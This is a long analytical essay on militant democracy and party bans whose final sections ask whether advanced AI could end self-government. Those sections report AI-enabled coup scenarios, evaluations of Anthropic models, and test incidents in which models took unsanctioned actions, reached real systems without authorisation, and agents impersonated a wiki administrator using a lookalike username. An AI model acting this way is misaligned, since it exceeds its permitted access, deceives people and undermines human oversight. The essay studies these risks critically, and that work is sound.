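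Critics often overestimate public opposition to party bans in the abstract. *Explaining Citizen Attitudes to Strategies of Democratic Defense in Europe* (de Leeuw and Bourne, 2020) analysed the answers of 195,405 people in 27 countries and found majority support for banning parties that wish to overthrow democracy, but the question named no party. In the poll of May 2026, more Germans opposed a ban on the AfD than supported one. People may agree that enemies of democracy deserve a ban but disagree about who those enemies are.

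Most of this research measures votes, although the doctrine is meant to keep democracy from collapsing. Schmotz and Gerschewski describe *Is Militant Democracy Effective?* as the first large statistical test of whether it does. The study covers public confidence, gradual decline and outright breakdown in democracies from 1945 to 2024. Even a good test will have difficulty answering this question, because democracies tend to ban parties when they are already in trouble, and breakdowns in established democracies are rare.

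Greece did not ban Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party that won about 7 per cent of the vote in 2012 and came third in 2015. Kouroutakis (2025) explains in *Against Militant Democracy* that the Greek constitution does not explicitly allow the dissolution of parties, so the state used milder measures. Prosecutors charged the party's leaders with running a criminal organisation after a supporter murdered a musician in 2013. The party lost all its seats in 2019, and a court convicted the leaders the next year. This is only one case, and the party's violence gave prosecutors grounds for charges, but it suggests that the necessity condition deserves more weight than German law gives it.

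### Bad guardians and bad rules

Some of these abuses were the fault of the officials, and others came from the rules themselves. A defender of militant democracy can say that dishonest people will abuse any power and that the doctrine is not to blame for them. This holds for the Honduran and Turkish cases, since an honest judge applying the rules as written would have kept the term limit in Honduras and left the headscarf amendment alone in Turkey. But honesty would not have improved the slave-trade clause, and an honest official applying the 1972 resolution would still have had to guess what "anti-constitutional" meant.

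A rule is badly designed if it works only in honest hands and gives power to people with a motive to cheat. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, object that militant democracy assumes a benevolent government that will use its powers only against real enemies of democracy. They find that European governments have often used such powers against religious minorities, while far-right parties kept growing. Bangladesh's interim government identified the danger, rewrote the statute and imposed a ban within days. Giving these tasks to separate bodies helps prevent abuse. In Slovenia, for example, Bugaric mentions that the Constitutional Court rejected as unfounded a petition to ban two left-wing parties, one of them an ordinary social democratic party.

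Party bans can spread to new targets even when everyone acts in good faith. A ban achieves little if the party can reopen under another name, so the state has to ban successors too, and someone must decide what counts as a successor. Days after the Socialist Reich Party's ban, Lower Saxony excluded 61 local lists from an election because so many former members were standing on them. Transparency International Georgia warns that amendments in Georgia would bar a dissolved party's former members from all political activity, without specifying how many of them another party could admit before it risked a ban itself. In the 1970s, the Social Democrat Herbert Wehner raised this problem when he asked of West Germany's exclusions, "When will the next group be due, and the one after that?" The problem is inherent in party bans, so better judges would reduce it but not eliminate it.

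Entrenchment makes a court's mistakes harder to correct. If a court misreads a statute, parliament can rewrite it, and if it misreads an ordinary constitutional provision, a large enough majority can amend the provision. If it misreads an unamendable provision, the only lawful responses are to wait for the judges to change their minds or to change the court's membership. Turkey's government enlarged its court, and Honduras's Congress had already dismissed most of the constitutional chamber before the ruling on term limits. In both countries, a court that no one could overrule became more dependent on the politicians it was meant to restrain. An international court can provide a remedy, but West Germany's teachers waited 23 years for one.

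Measures against a temporary danger also tend to outlast it. Germany's ban on the Communist Party is still formally in force after seventy years. Rigoll notes that the 1972 resolution was never officially revoked. In 2004, Baden-Württemberg refused to employ a teacher because he belonged to an antifascist group, until a court found that the authorities had not properly weighed his conduct. The slave-trade clause did lapse on its fixed expiry date, which limited the harm. But an expiry date would weaken a rule if the danger were still there when that date arrived.

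## Modern theories of when democracies may defend themselves

Loewenstein urged democracies to fight their enemies but never worked out how far they could go. Scholars returned to the question around 2000, and the most systematic theories date from the past dozen years. They start from what the American political scientist Alexander Kirshner calls the paradox of democracy's self-defence, which is that a state that takes away political rights to save democracy may damage democracy by doing so. Schupmann's *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism* quotes Kirshner's point that doing nothing about a threat can also leave a country less democratic. Theorists therefore have to decide which loss is worse, and their answers depend on what they think a democracy most needs to keep.

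### A core that judges can apply

Rijpkema argues that a democracy may defend its ability to correct mistakes. Courts applying this idea need to know when a democracy has lost that ability, so he identified what it depends on. Regular elections let voters punish a government that ignores what they have learned. Voters can do this only if they have another party to choose, so parties must be free to form and compete. Free speech lets anyone point out a failing policy or suggest a better one. The state may act against a party that threatens elections, competition or free speech. This includes a party that would outlaw the opposition, but not one that would halve pensions, however cruel its opponents think the policy. Rijpkema dropped van den Bergh's riskier proposal that parties must first accept a list of principles.

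Even when a party qualifies for a ban, the state does not have to impose one. Banning even a splinter group has what Kirshner calls democratic costs, because some voters lose their party. Rijpkema's rule of thumb is to wait until the danger from the party exceeds these costs. A ban comes too early if the party has just formed, since its opponents should first try to defeat it in debate, and too late if the party is about to win. In Algeria, the army halted an election in January 1992 after the Islamic Salvation Front had won the first round, and a civil war followed. Between these extremes, Rijpkema leaves the timing to the government and the final decision to the courts. The rule is sensible but imprecise, because nobody can measure a party's danger and the democratic costs of a ban on the same scale.

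He relies on procedure to make up for some of this looseness. He prefers several levels of courts to Germany's single one, so that the highest judges can learn from arguments that others have already tested, and he wants an international court above them. He would also rather have a public prosecutor than a government or parliament request a ban, though he admits that the Dutch prosecutor answers to a minister.

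Rijpkema would outlaw successor parties after a ban, but he would welcome former members back into politics and let other parties take up the issues the banned party had raised. As evidence that bans can work, he cited research in 2015 finding that the successors of Turkey's Refah and Belgium's Vlaams Blok were less antidemocratic than the originals. The later record of the AKP, Refah's eventual successor, has made the Turkish example look much weaker.

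Patrick Nitzschner, writing in The Loop, objects that theories like Rijpkema's favour whatever institutions already exist. If a theory treats elections as the core of democracy, it allows the state to suppress people who oppose voting, and Rijpkema explicitly accepts this. A party might, for example, want to replace parliament with citizens chosen by lot, as ancient Athens filled most of its offices. Its members may believe this would make the country more democratic, even though it would end the elections that Rijpkema wants to protect. Nitzschner agrees that there can be good reasons to vote against such a party, but not that they justify forbidding its proposal in advance.

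Based on his own reasoning, Rijpkema could reply that if citizens who regretted the change could bring elections back, they could still correct their mistake, so the argument from irreversibility would give no ground for a ban. But to say this, he would have to treat elections as the usual means of self-correction, not as part of its definition.

### The rights of antidemocrats

Kirshner's theory centres on the right to participate, which he thinks people who want to end democracy also have. Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013) quotes his conclusion that societies must "steadfastly defend the rights of both democrats" and antidemocrats. On this view, the state may intervene when antidemocrats stop other people from participating, and only to restore those people's participation. It must not use the intervention to create a better democracy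 than it had before.

One of Kirshner's examples is the American Democratic Party between the Civil War and the 1960s. In the South the party excluded Black people from membership, and its supporters used violence and intimidation to keep them from voting. The party clearly falls under Kirshner's test, though it would not fall under a test limited to parties that plan to end voting, because it was winning elections and had no need to abolish them. The case also suggests a remedy milder than a ban. In much of the South the Democratic primary effectively decided the election, and only white people could vote in it. The Supreme Court ruled against these white primaries in 1944, which gave Black voters a right to take part and left the party in existence. Kirshner thinks the United States was also right not to take the vote away from the Dixiecrats, the Southern Democrats who opposed their party's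 civil rights programme in the late 1940s.

According to Theuns (2023), in *Is the European Union a militant democracy?*, Kirshner also holds that restrictions must be temporary, because they themselves harm democracy, and that the state should aim to restore antidemocrats' equal standing. But Theuns thinks Kirshner lets the state intervene too easily. For example, a man who threatens one voter outside a polling station violates her right to participate, but the police can deal with him, and banning his party might do more harm than his threat did.

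Liberal Currents' *Antidemocratic Candidates and Democracy* makes the opposite complaint, that waiting until someone interferes with participation is waiting too long. Its example is Kach, an Israeli party whose leader, Meir Kahane, proposed to expel Arabs by force. If Kach is on the ballot, Arab citizens have the same number of votes as everyone else, but they are the only group that could be expelled as a result of the election, so they are not taking part as equals.

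This is a serious objection, and Israel did bar Kach from the 1988 election. But the objection moves the test from what a party does to what it proposes, and some ordinary proposals, such as a bill to disenfranchise prisoners, would take the vote from one group. A court that accepted the argument would need to decide how bad a proposal has to be to justify a ban. Kirshner's focus on interference avoids that question, but it leaves the targets of such proposals to live with the threat.

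### Schupmann's package

Schupmann's main example is Hungary, where the Fidesz party won a large enough parliamentary majority in 2010 to rewrite the constitution, and did so. Fidesz limited free speech, redrew electoral districts to its advantage and undermined the independence of the courts. Elections continued, and many voters approved. Schupmann argues that theorists who defend only political rights cannot recognise such a government as a threat until very late. He instead treats basic liberal rights, including freedom of conscience and equality before the law, as the core of what a democracy should defend.

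Schupmann uses a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Rawls to explain why those rights should bind a majority that no longer wants them. Imagine agents who must agree on the basic rules of a society, each on behalf of one citizen, without knowing which one. An agent who made Catholicism compulsory might turn out to represent a Muslim. None of them would take that risk, so all would choose rights that let every citizen pursue her own aims. Schupmann infers that "the people", when they make a constitution, would never authorise the voters of a particular year to abolish these rights.

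He defends them with three measures that depend on one another:

- **Unamendable rights.** These make an amendment void if it abolishes a basic right. Without them, it is hard to fault a party for proposing a change that the constitution allows.
- **Restrictions on political rights.** These keep organisations that would abolish basic rights out of office. Otherwise a party could leave the constitution's text alone, appoint loyal judges and break it through ordinary laws.
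- **A constitutional court.** Somebody has to decide when an amendment or a party has crossed the line. Dinnin (2025), in *Democracy despite Itself*, a review of Schupmann's 2024 book of that name, notes that he would let this court strike down what other branches do but not make policy itself.

This explains well why an eternity clause gives little protection on its own. One weakness is that both of the other measures rely on the court, which an elected government can capture.

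Schupmann's theory does not quite escape the paradox of self-defence, as he says it does. He argues that the state restricts political rights to protect something more fundamental, but the list of basic liberties he quotes from Rawls includes "the political liberties and freedom of association", so a party ban still infringes some basic rights to protect others. The thought experiment also shows at most that a rule is fair. It does not settle whether judges may enforce a fair rule for ever against voters who reject it, and Waldron's point about honest disagreement still applies to that question. Rawls himself called democracy's self-defence a "practical dilemma which philosophy alone cannot resolve".

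Dinnin suspects that Schupmann's theory is militant liberalism rather than militant democracy, since Schupmann does not trust citizens to protect liberal rights by voting. He reports that Schupmann would act long before a threat is imminent, and would restrict not only parties but also demonstrations and messages meant to delegitimise democracy. As safeguards, Schupmann would restrict organisations but leave their members free to live as they like in private, and would make every restriction public, reversible and open to appeal. But West Germany also acted early in the 1970s, excluding people who had not yet endangered anything.

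### The two-condition test

Theuns draws the existential threat and necessity conditions from Kirshner and Rijpkema. His necessity condition rules out restrictions that would fail, as well as those that a milder measure could replace. If a ban would not stop the threat, Theuns thinks a democracy should not debase its principles by imposing it.

The conditions apply only to militant measures, which Theuns defines narrowly as those that take equal civil or political rights away from particular actors. A law against paramilitary uniforms is not militant in this sense, even if parliament passes it with one party in mind, because it binds everybody and the penalty is an ordinary fine or prison term. A government can justify such a law more easily, and should try it before militant measures.

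Theuns then applies the test to the European Union's powers over its member states. In October 2021 the Union's Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Theuns does not consider a fine militant, because it leaves the country's vote intact. But Article 7 of the Union's founding treaty allows the other governments to suspend a member's vote in the Council, which helps make European law. That country's citizens would still have to obey European laws but would no longer have an equal say in them.

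He accepts that an autocratic member could threaten democracy throughout the Union, since its ministers help make law for everyone. But he argues that suspending its vote fails the necessity condition, because the democratic members could separate from it instead. The treaties provide no way to expel a member, so he suggests that they could be amended to allow it, or that the democratic members could all leave together and found a new union.

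Separating from an autocratic member state seems a very remote alternative to suspending its vote in the Council. If such remote alternatives count, hardly any restriction will ever be necessary, but if only practical ones count, somebody must judge what is practical, and reasonable people will disagree. Separation might also harm that state's citizens far more than losing the vote would, as Theuns recognises, though he denies that any country has a right to membership. His argument works only for associations that members can leave, and he says that people cannot escape a state's authority in this way.

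### Who decides who the enemy is

Some theorists reject the doctrine even with these limits. Baume and Ragazzoni set out three objections by Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman, who are among the few present-day theorists to side with Kelsen:

1. Self-government always involves some political risk, and militant democracy is a cure more dangerous than the disease.
2. The choice of who counts as an enemy is arbitrary. It settles who belongs to the political community, and people cannot settle that by voting, because they would first have to know who may vote.
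3. Those in power can use the doctrine to exclude rivals who threaten only their own position.

Baume and Ragazzoni answer the charge of arbitrariness with a Swiss referendum of February 2020, in which voters extended the law against racial discrimination to cover sexual orientation. They take this as proof that a democracy can decide by democratic procedure which kinds of speech it will not accept. This is only a partial answer, because the Swiss prohibited certain conduct without deciding who belonged to the political community. The law's opponents could vote in that referendum and in every later one.

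Written criteria answer the objection better. If the law already says that a party may not seek to end elections, judges have a rule to apply. They still have to work out what the party intends, but judges do that in every murder trial. Abuse is a harder objection to answer, and the bans in Thailand and Bangladesh show that it happens. Baume and Ragazzoni treat the question as a choice between two real risks, since a democracy without the power to ban parties is also at risk.

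The severity of the restriction matters as well. Writing on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Kjartan Koch Mikalsen cites the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller's distinction between banning a party and stripping a person of all political rights. A person whose party is banned can join another or start one with different aims, and so keeps a claim on the political system. Mikalsen mentions an even milder measure, which lets the party exist but keeps it off the ballot.

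### Elitism and the social alternative

Loewenstein's view that fascists would always win a contest of emotions implies a low opinion of voters. Malkopoulou and Norman argue in *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* that militant democracy still rests on this attitude. *Citizens as Militant Democrats* describes the related charge that dealing with the intolerant from the top down looks uncomfortably like rule by experts. The procedural alternative, which is close to Kelsen's, lets every party compete. Malkopoulou and Norman think it avoids elitism but ignores the social conditions that make democracies unstable. They prefer a social model, in which the state keeps political competition open and makes people more secure and more equal, so that fewer of them turn to antidemocratic movements.

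Critics have called this model elitist too. If the state offers people welfare so that they will stop voting for extremists, it seems to treat their opinions as symptoms of poverty. Mikalsen replies that everyone can be swayed by something other than reasons, and that inequality makes a whole society easier to sway. He adds that elected officials have a duty to look after democratic institutions. A militant democrat can borrow the first reply, because a rule against abolishing elections need not assume that voters are stupid, only that they sometimes make mistakes and will want to be able to correct them.

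Schupmann complains that these critics have no answer to an openly antidemocratic party that is about to win. He is right about that case, since social policy takes years to work. But Mikalsen argues that a country should try not to reach that point, and he accepts that legal restrictions may still be important, so the two approaches are compatible. The social model is also risky, because redistribution is an ordinary subject of party politics. If a government presents it as the defence of democracy, people who merely want lower taxes start to look like democracy's enemies.

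### Changing the electoral rules

Kouroutakis proposes "strategic democracy". A party ban controls the supply of antidemocratic parties, but he wants to work on the demand side, by which he means using electoral rules that defeat parties with more enemies than supporters. "Demand" is a slightly misleading word, since these rules change how votes count rather than what voters want. For example, in France's two-round presidential election of 2002, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the runoff with 17 per cent of the vote. Almost everyone else then united against him, and he finished with 18 per cent. Nobody lost the right to stand or vote, and no judge had to examine his programme.

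Electoral rules cannot keep an antidemocratic party out of power once it is popular enough. Rules that favour large parties keep extremists out while they are small but may help them once they grow. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 per cent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. Such rules also hurt harmless small parties. Kouroutakis values electoral systems for appearing neutral about a party's ideas, but they look less neutral if the parties in office change them to stop a particular rival. Still, where a runoff would be enough to keep an extremist party out of power, a ban would hardly meet the necessity condition.

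### Threats that are not parties

These theorists are all concerned with citizens who use their own rights against democracy. In *From Content to Structure in Democratic Self-Defense* (June 2026), the Taiwanese legal scholar You-Hao Lai argues that this leaves out much of the present danger. According to Lai, recent theory mostly ignores foreign states, although Loewenstein included subversion from abroad in 1937. It also concentrates on the content of what people say, when manipulation now depends on personal data, machine-written text and the algorithms that decide what people see. Censors who remove one false story at a time will always be behind, and adding more true stories does not help if the manipulators' aim is to exhaust people's attention.

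Lai therefore argues that a democracy has to protect the conditions under which reliable information can reach the public, because he considers them a precondition of democratic self-government. He would do this by regulating systems instead of opinions. Privacy law would restrict the data that foreign governments use to target people. AI developers would have to meet safety standards, and platforms would have to detect networks of fake accounts and trace covert foreign money. The state would not need to decide what is true, and Lai would keep judicial review and proportionality.

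Few of these measures take political rights from anyone, so most would not count as militant under Theuns's definition. That makes them easier to justify, but it also makes it unclear whether they need the doctrine at all. Kuo (2026), in *The State of (Militant) Democracy*, expressed this doubt in March about earlier proposals for Taiwan. He argued that sovereign states already have ways to resist foreign interference, and that militant democracy concerns enemies within. He also warned that calling a regulation militant democracy may encourage judges to examine it less strictly and make governments feel less need to justify it.

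Kuo's warning is somewhat persuasive, because "the integrity of the information environment" is much vaguer than "regular elections". Every democracy's public debate is flawed, and it is hard to say when the flaws threaten democracy's survival. It can also be hard to tell whether a threat is foreign, as it was in Romania, where a governing party had reportedly paid for part of the TikTok campaign.

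Lai's more lasting contribution is to identify what a democracy needs before asking what endangers it. On this approach, the danger can come from a foreign government or from the way a technology works, even if no citizen wanted to abolish democracy. A defender of the approach must still show that what is being protected is a precondition of self-government, and that losing it would be more than a setback.

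### Limits that several theories share

These theorists disagree about how much belongs to democracy's core and how early the state may act, but several of them accept the following limits:

1. **A limited core.** The state may defend only what democracy depends on, and must leave the rest to voters. Rijpkema and Kirshner keep this core small. Schupmann's is larger, but he too would leave the rest of the constitution open to amendment.
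2. **A serious danger.** Rijpkema and Theuns require a threat to democracy itself, and Kirshner requires a threat to other people's participation. Schupmann would act earlier than any of them.
3. **No milder alternative.** Theuns and Kirshner reject a restriction if a more democratic response would work. Theuns also rejects one that would not work.
4. **A way back.** Kirshner wants restrictions to be temporary, Schupmann wants them to be reversible, and Rijpkema wants former members of banned parties to return to politics.
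5. **An independent court.** Rijpkema and Schupmann both give judges the final decision and want those affected to be able to challenge a restriction.

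## The evidence that advanced AI could end self-government

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence about what one would do to a democracy is indirect. Much of it supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. Countries have often lost self-government and later recovered it. Spain's democracy fell in 1939, for example, and Spaniards voted freely again in 1977. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that people could not recover from losing power to AI.

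Historical correlations show which conditions accompanied democracy, but no country has yet lost those conditions through automation. Theoretical models can show that a loss of self-government would be permanent, but only if their assumptions are true. Tests show how current AI systems behave under constraints, but people can stop these tests, so they are not examples of permanent loss. Forecasts mostly estimate when powerful AI will arrive. A forecast of permanent disempowerment is especially hard to learn from, because if it came true, nobody could use the result to make a better decision.

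### When a state no longer needs its people

Kulveit and colleagues base their account of gradual displacement on how much economies depend on people. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of American GDP, and the share paid to workers has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI could do the harder tasks too, people would have no other work to move to and no wages to spend.

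People might not notice in time that they are losing self-government. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every job. Voters could in principle tax the machines or reserve some work for people. But firms that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the laws they win increase their profits further. Meanwhile, AI systems would produce more of the news and entertainment from which voters form their opinions.

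They think the loss would be permanent because automation would remove a limit on past regimes. Even the cruellest needed living people to work, fight and obey, so a government or ideology that ruined its own population eventually ruined itself. The reasoning is plausible, but it requires machines to replace people in nearly every essential role. If power stations or police forces still depended on human staff, those people could refuse to work.

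Whether rulers shared power because they needed their people is partly a historical question. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why democracies arose and why they lasted. He found three main reasons for elites to extend the vote:

- **Growth and equality.** As the gap between rich and poor narrowed, the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution. They also had less to fear once they could move their capital abroad.
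- **War.** Rulers needed large armies and the taxes to pay for them, and they offered political rights in exchange. European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars.
- **Skilled work.** Industry came to depend on educated workers, who could bargain for more.

Von Knebel is more doubtful that rulers gave way because they feared armed citizens, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. He also asks why democracies survived. One study he cites found that GDP per head rises by about 20 per cent after a country democratises. Democracies have a good record in war, partly because they choose their wars more carefully. They have also handled information better than dictatorships such as the Soviet Union, whose central planners could not process enough of it.

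Automation could weaken most of these supports. Drones reduce the need for soldiers, and AI reduces the need for skilled workers. AI could also let a dictator process the information that Soviet planners could not, and von Knebel thinks this is the advantage democracies are most likely to lose. The closest existing comparison is the Gulf monarchies, which live on oil revenue and give their citizens services but little power. He suggests that automated autocracies of this kind might be the most stable, because they would also be popular.

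This evidence is suggestive, but it consists mostly of correlations among a small number of countries, as von Knebel acknowledges. His focus on reforms that rulers began or helped along, leaving out revolutions, also favours explanations based on rulers' interests. There are counterexamples too. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago without taking the vote from anyone. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to ignore them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

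The conditions that help democracy begin may therefore matter less once it is established. But Norway still needs the work of its nurses and engineers, and no democracy has yet stopped needing the work of most of its citizens all at once. The history is a reason to worry that automation would weaken democracy, but it cannot show that democracy would collapse, let alone permanently.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The criticism is fair, because chip factories and power grids need a functioning society around them, and a country full of impoverished workers might not keep building data centres. An interruption would give people time to respond, but it would not by itself restore the influence they had already lost.

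### Seizing power with an obedient machine

*AI-enabled coups* argues that AI could free a would-be dictator from depending on soldiers and officials. History supports the claim that would-be dictators have depended on them. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The claim that AI could soon replace such troops is a forecast.

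Some Americans want their country to build superintelligence before China does because they expect it to give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adopts that assumption without defending it and examines what else would follow. Such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But a system that could overpower China could also overpower the rest of the United States. Whoever controlled it, perhaps one company or a single project leader, could stage a coup that nobody was strong enough to stop. An arms race between the two countries would increase this danger because developers would have to work quickly and in secret.

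This is a strong reply to people who want to race for the sake of democracy, because they already accept its premise. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

An AI company might also gain power before any government noticed. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them. If those systems speed up a company's research, its lead over competitors grows, and it may decide to release less. Stix and colleagues fear that this could disrupt democratic institutions, slowly or abruptly. They acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally, so their account is a scenario that still needs evidence.

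The danger exists even without an arms race. Suppose an American defence agency builds a superintelligence that does exactly what it is told, and the head of the programme decides to take power. The president sends troops to the data centres, and the system defeats them. Congress orders the agency to hand over control, and the agency refuses. Elections could continue only as long as the person in control allowed them. According to this argument, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whichever country built it. Its proponents allow two possible exceptions.

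Democracy might survive if AI progressed slowly enough that no new generation of systems could overpower all the copies of the previous one, and if control of AI stayed widely shared. But advanced AI needs very expensive computers, its developers have good commercial reasons not to share it, and distributing it widely would make misuse easier.

The other exception is a superintelligence that protects democracy by refusing any order to violate people's liberties. It would have to refuse its makers too, so they could not correct it if they had defined democracy badly. In that respect it would resemble an eternity clause with a guardian nobody could replace. Legislators would need to require a public, auditable training process while the developers were still too weak to defy the law.

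The defence agency example depends on one system being far ahead of all its rivals and on the programme's staff being unable to sabotage it, and neither is certain. The example does give a good reason to expect a seizure of power to last longer than past ones, since a machine army would not mutiny. But rulers also die and their heirs quarrel, so showing that the seizure would be permanent would require a further argument about who inherits control of the machines.

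### What tests of present systems can show

The best-known case for expecting AI to escape human control is theoretical. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that very capable systems will pursue goals, and that these are likely to be the wrong goals. To show how quickly AI can pass human ability, they cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from nothing in three days and became better than any person. But Go, unlike running a country, has fixed rules and a clear winner.

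Some of the most detailed outside evidence on present AI systems is about Anthropic's and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims their developers had not intended. It claimed the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected. It also conceded that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grew.

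In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and only secondarily because of safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

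The review matters because of the reason it gives for thinking the models are safe. If people are safe mainly because a system is not yet capable of serious harm, that protection will disappear as the system improves. The review is not evidence that the models are misaligned.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

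The estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

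The companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

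Faster research, though not itself a loss of control, would leave developers less time to discover whether their methods of control still work on a stronger system. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be worst when progress is fastest. METR's finding makes their assumption of a rapid leap somewhat more credible, but a doubling of speed is still far short of the sudden jump that a decisive military advantage would require.

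Current AI systems have also crossed limits that people set for them. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards.

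Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search of its records, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

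In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to describing such systems as rebels because the word implies they have human motives, but he still finds the incidents worrying. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for working on their tasks together. They posed as one of its administrators by replacing a letter in his username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

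Moody's objection leaves most of the danger in place, because a system can cause harm while completing a task without wanting to rule. It does weaken the case for treating these incidents as small-scale versions of a takeover. People found out what had happened and could change the conditions, as the AI Security Institute did when it stopped giving models internet access by default. The incidents are good evidence that restrictions on AI can fail and that people may learn of it late, but weak evidence about whether people could regain control from a far more capable system.

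*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models pretty well aligned but expresses serious concern about future ones. These views are consistent because an alignment method that works while people can check a model's answers may fail when they no longer can.

### Overseeing something far more capable

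Suppose engineers solved that problem and built a superintelligence that tried to carry out its instructions. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could then give it a limited role in government and remain in charge. He imagines a system with authority over one defined area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Its mandate needs regular renewal by human institutions, which keep all other powers and may suspend or dissolve the arrangement. Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements for legitimate authority.

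| Requirement | Difficulty with a far more capable system | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow the reasons for its decisions | New political theory |
| Non-domination | It could interfere in people's lives at will, even if it never does | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity (deciding matters as locally as possible) | It does each further task better, so its remit keeps growing | Better institutions |
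| Resilience | A great deal depends on one system | Better institutions, such as several systems that check one another |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its explanations or be sure that sanctions will work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | It must accept limits that it could escape | Technical progress |

Rost calls the failures in the first four rows structural because he expects them to persist however engineers build the system. On legitimacy, he distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Researchers may one day solve the problem of opacity by learning to read an AI's reasoning in full. But if the AI governs well because it can think in ways that people cannot, they might read every step and still not understand it. Restricting it to reasoning that people can follow would remove the advantage they appointed it for.

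The system's remit could grow without anyone breaking the rules. Legislatures might give it another area to run because it had done well in the last. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. Because most problems of government overlap, it could usually show that doing its own job properly meant dealing with a neighbouring one. Germany's Constitutional Court raised a similar concern about the European Union in its Lisbon judgment, but members of the Bundestag can understand a treaty and vote against the next transfer of powers.

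Safeguards that are separate today might also fail together. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a parliamentary committee advised by economists, and a government can replace the bank's governor. With a superintelligence, each of these checks would depend on people being able to judge its performance. If they could not, a formal right to switch it off would be of little use, because they would not know when to exercise it.

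Rost considers the objection that his test is rigged because it applies standards designed for people to something defined as exceeding them. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same six requirements. This shows that the test can be passed, but it does not entirely remove the circularity, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work. The definition already implies that they fail. Whether superintelligence would create such a gap remains an open question. As Rost notes, people can partly supervise models stronger than themselves. They might also use other AI systems to help.

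His analysis is therefore a theoretical model of what would follow from a very large gap, and it does not estimate how likely that gap is. It is still important to the argument because it explains how people could lose self-government to a well-behaved system that they had lawfully appointed and could in theory dismiss. People could also build a superintelligence and give it no authority, but they would have to resist the same temptation to hand over one more task.

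### Whether superintelligence is near, or a coherent idea

Some critics reject the concept of superintelligence. Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than humans overall. A calculator, for example, is better than any mathematician at arithmetic but useless at everything else. This is a good objection to ranking intelligence on a single scale, but a weaker one to defining superintelligence by the tasks a system can do. If a system outperformed people at nearly all cognitive work, employers and generals could replace people with it without deciding whether it was smarter overall.

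There may also be limits to what any intelligence could achieve. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lists obstacles that more data and computing power may not remove. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors ruin long predictions, and some problems take too much computation to solve exactly. No theory settles what a society should try to optimise. These limits make it doubtful that a machine could govern perfectly, but they apply to people too, and a system would only need to outplan its human opponents to take power from them.

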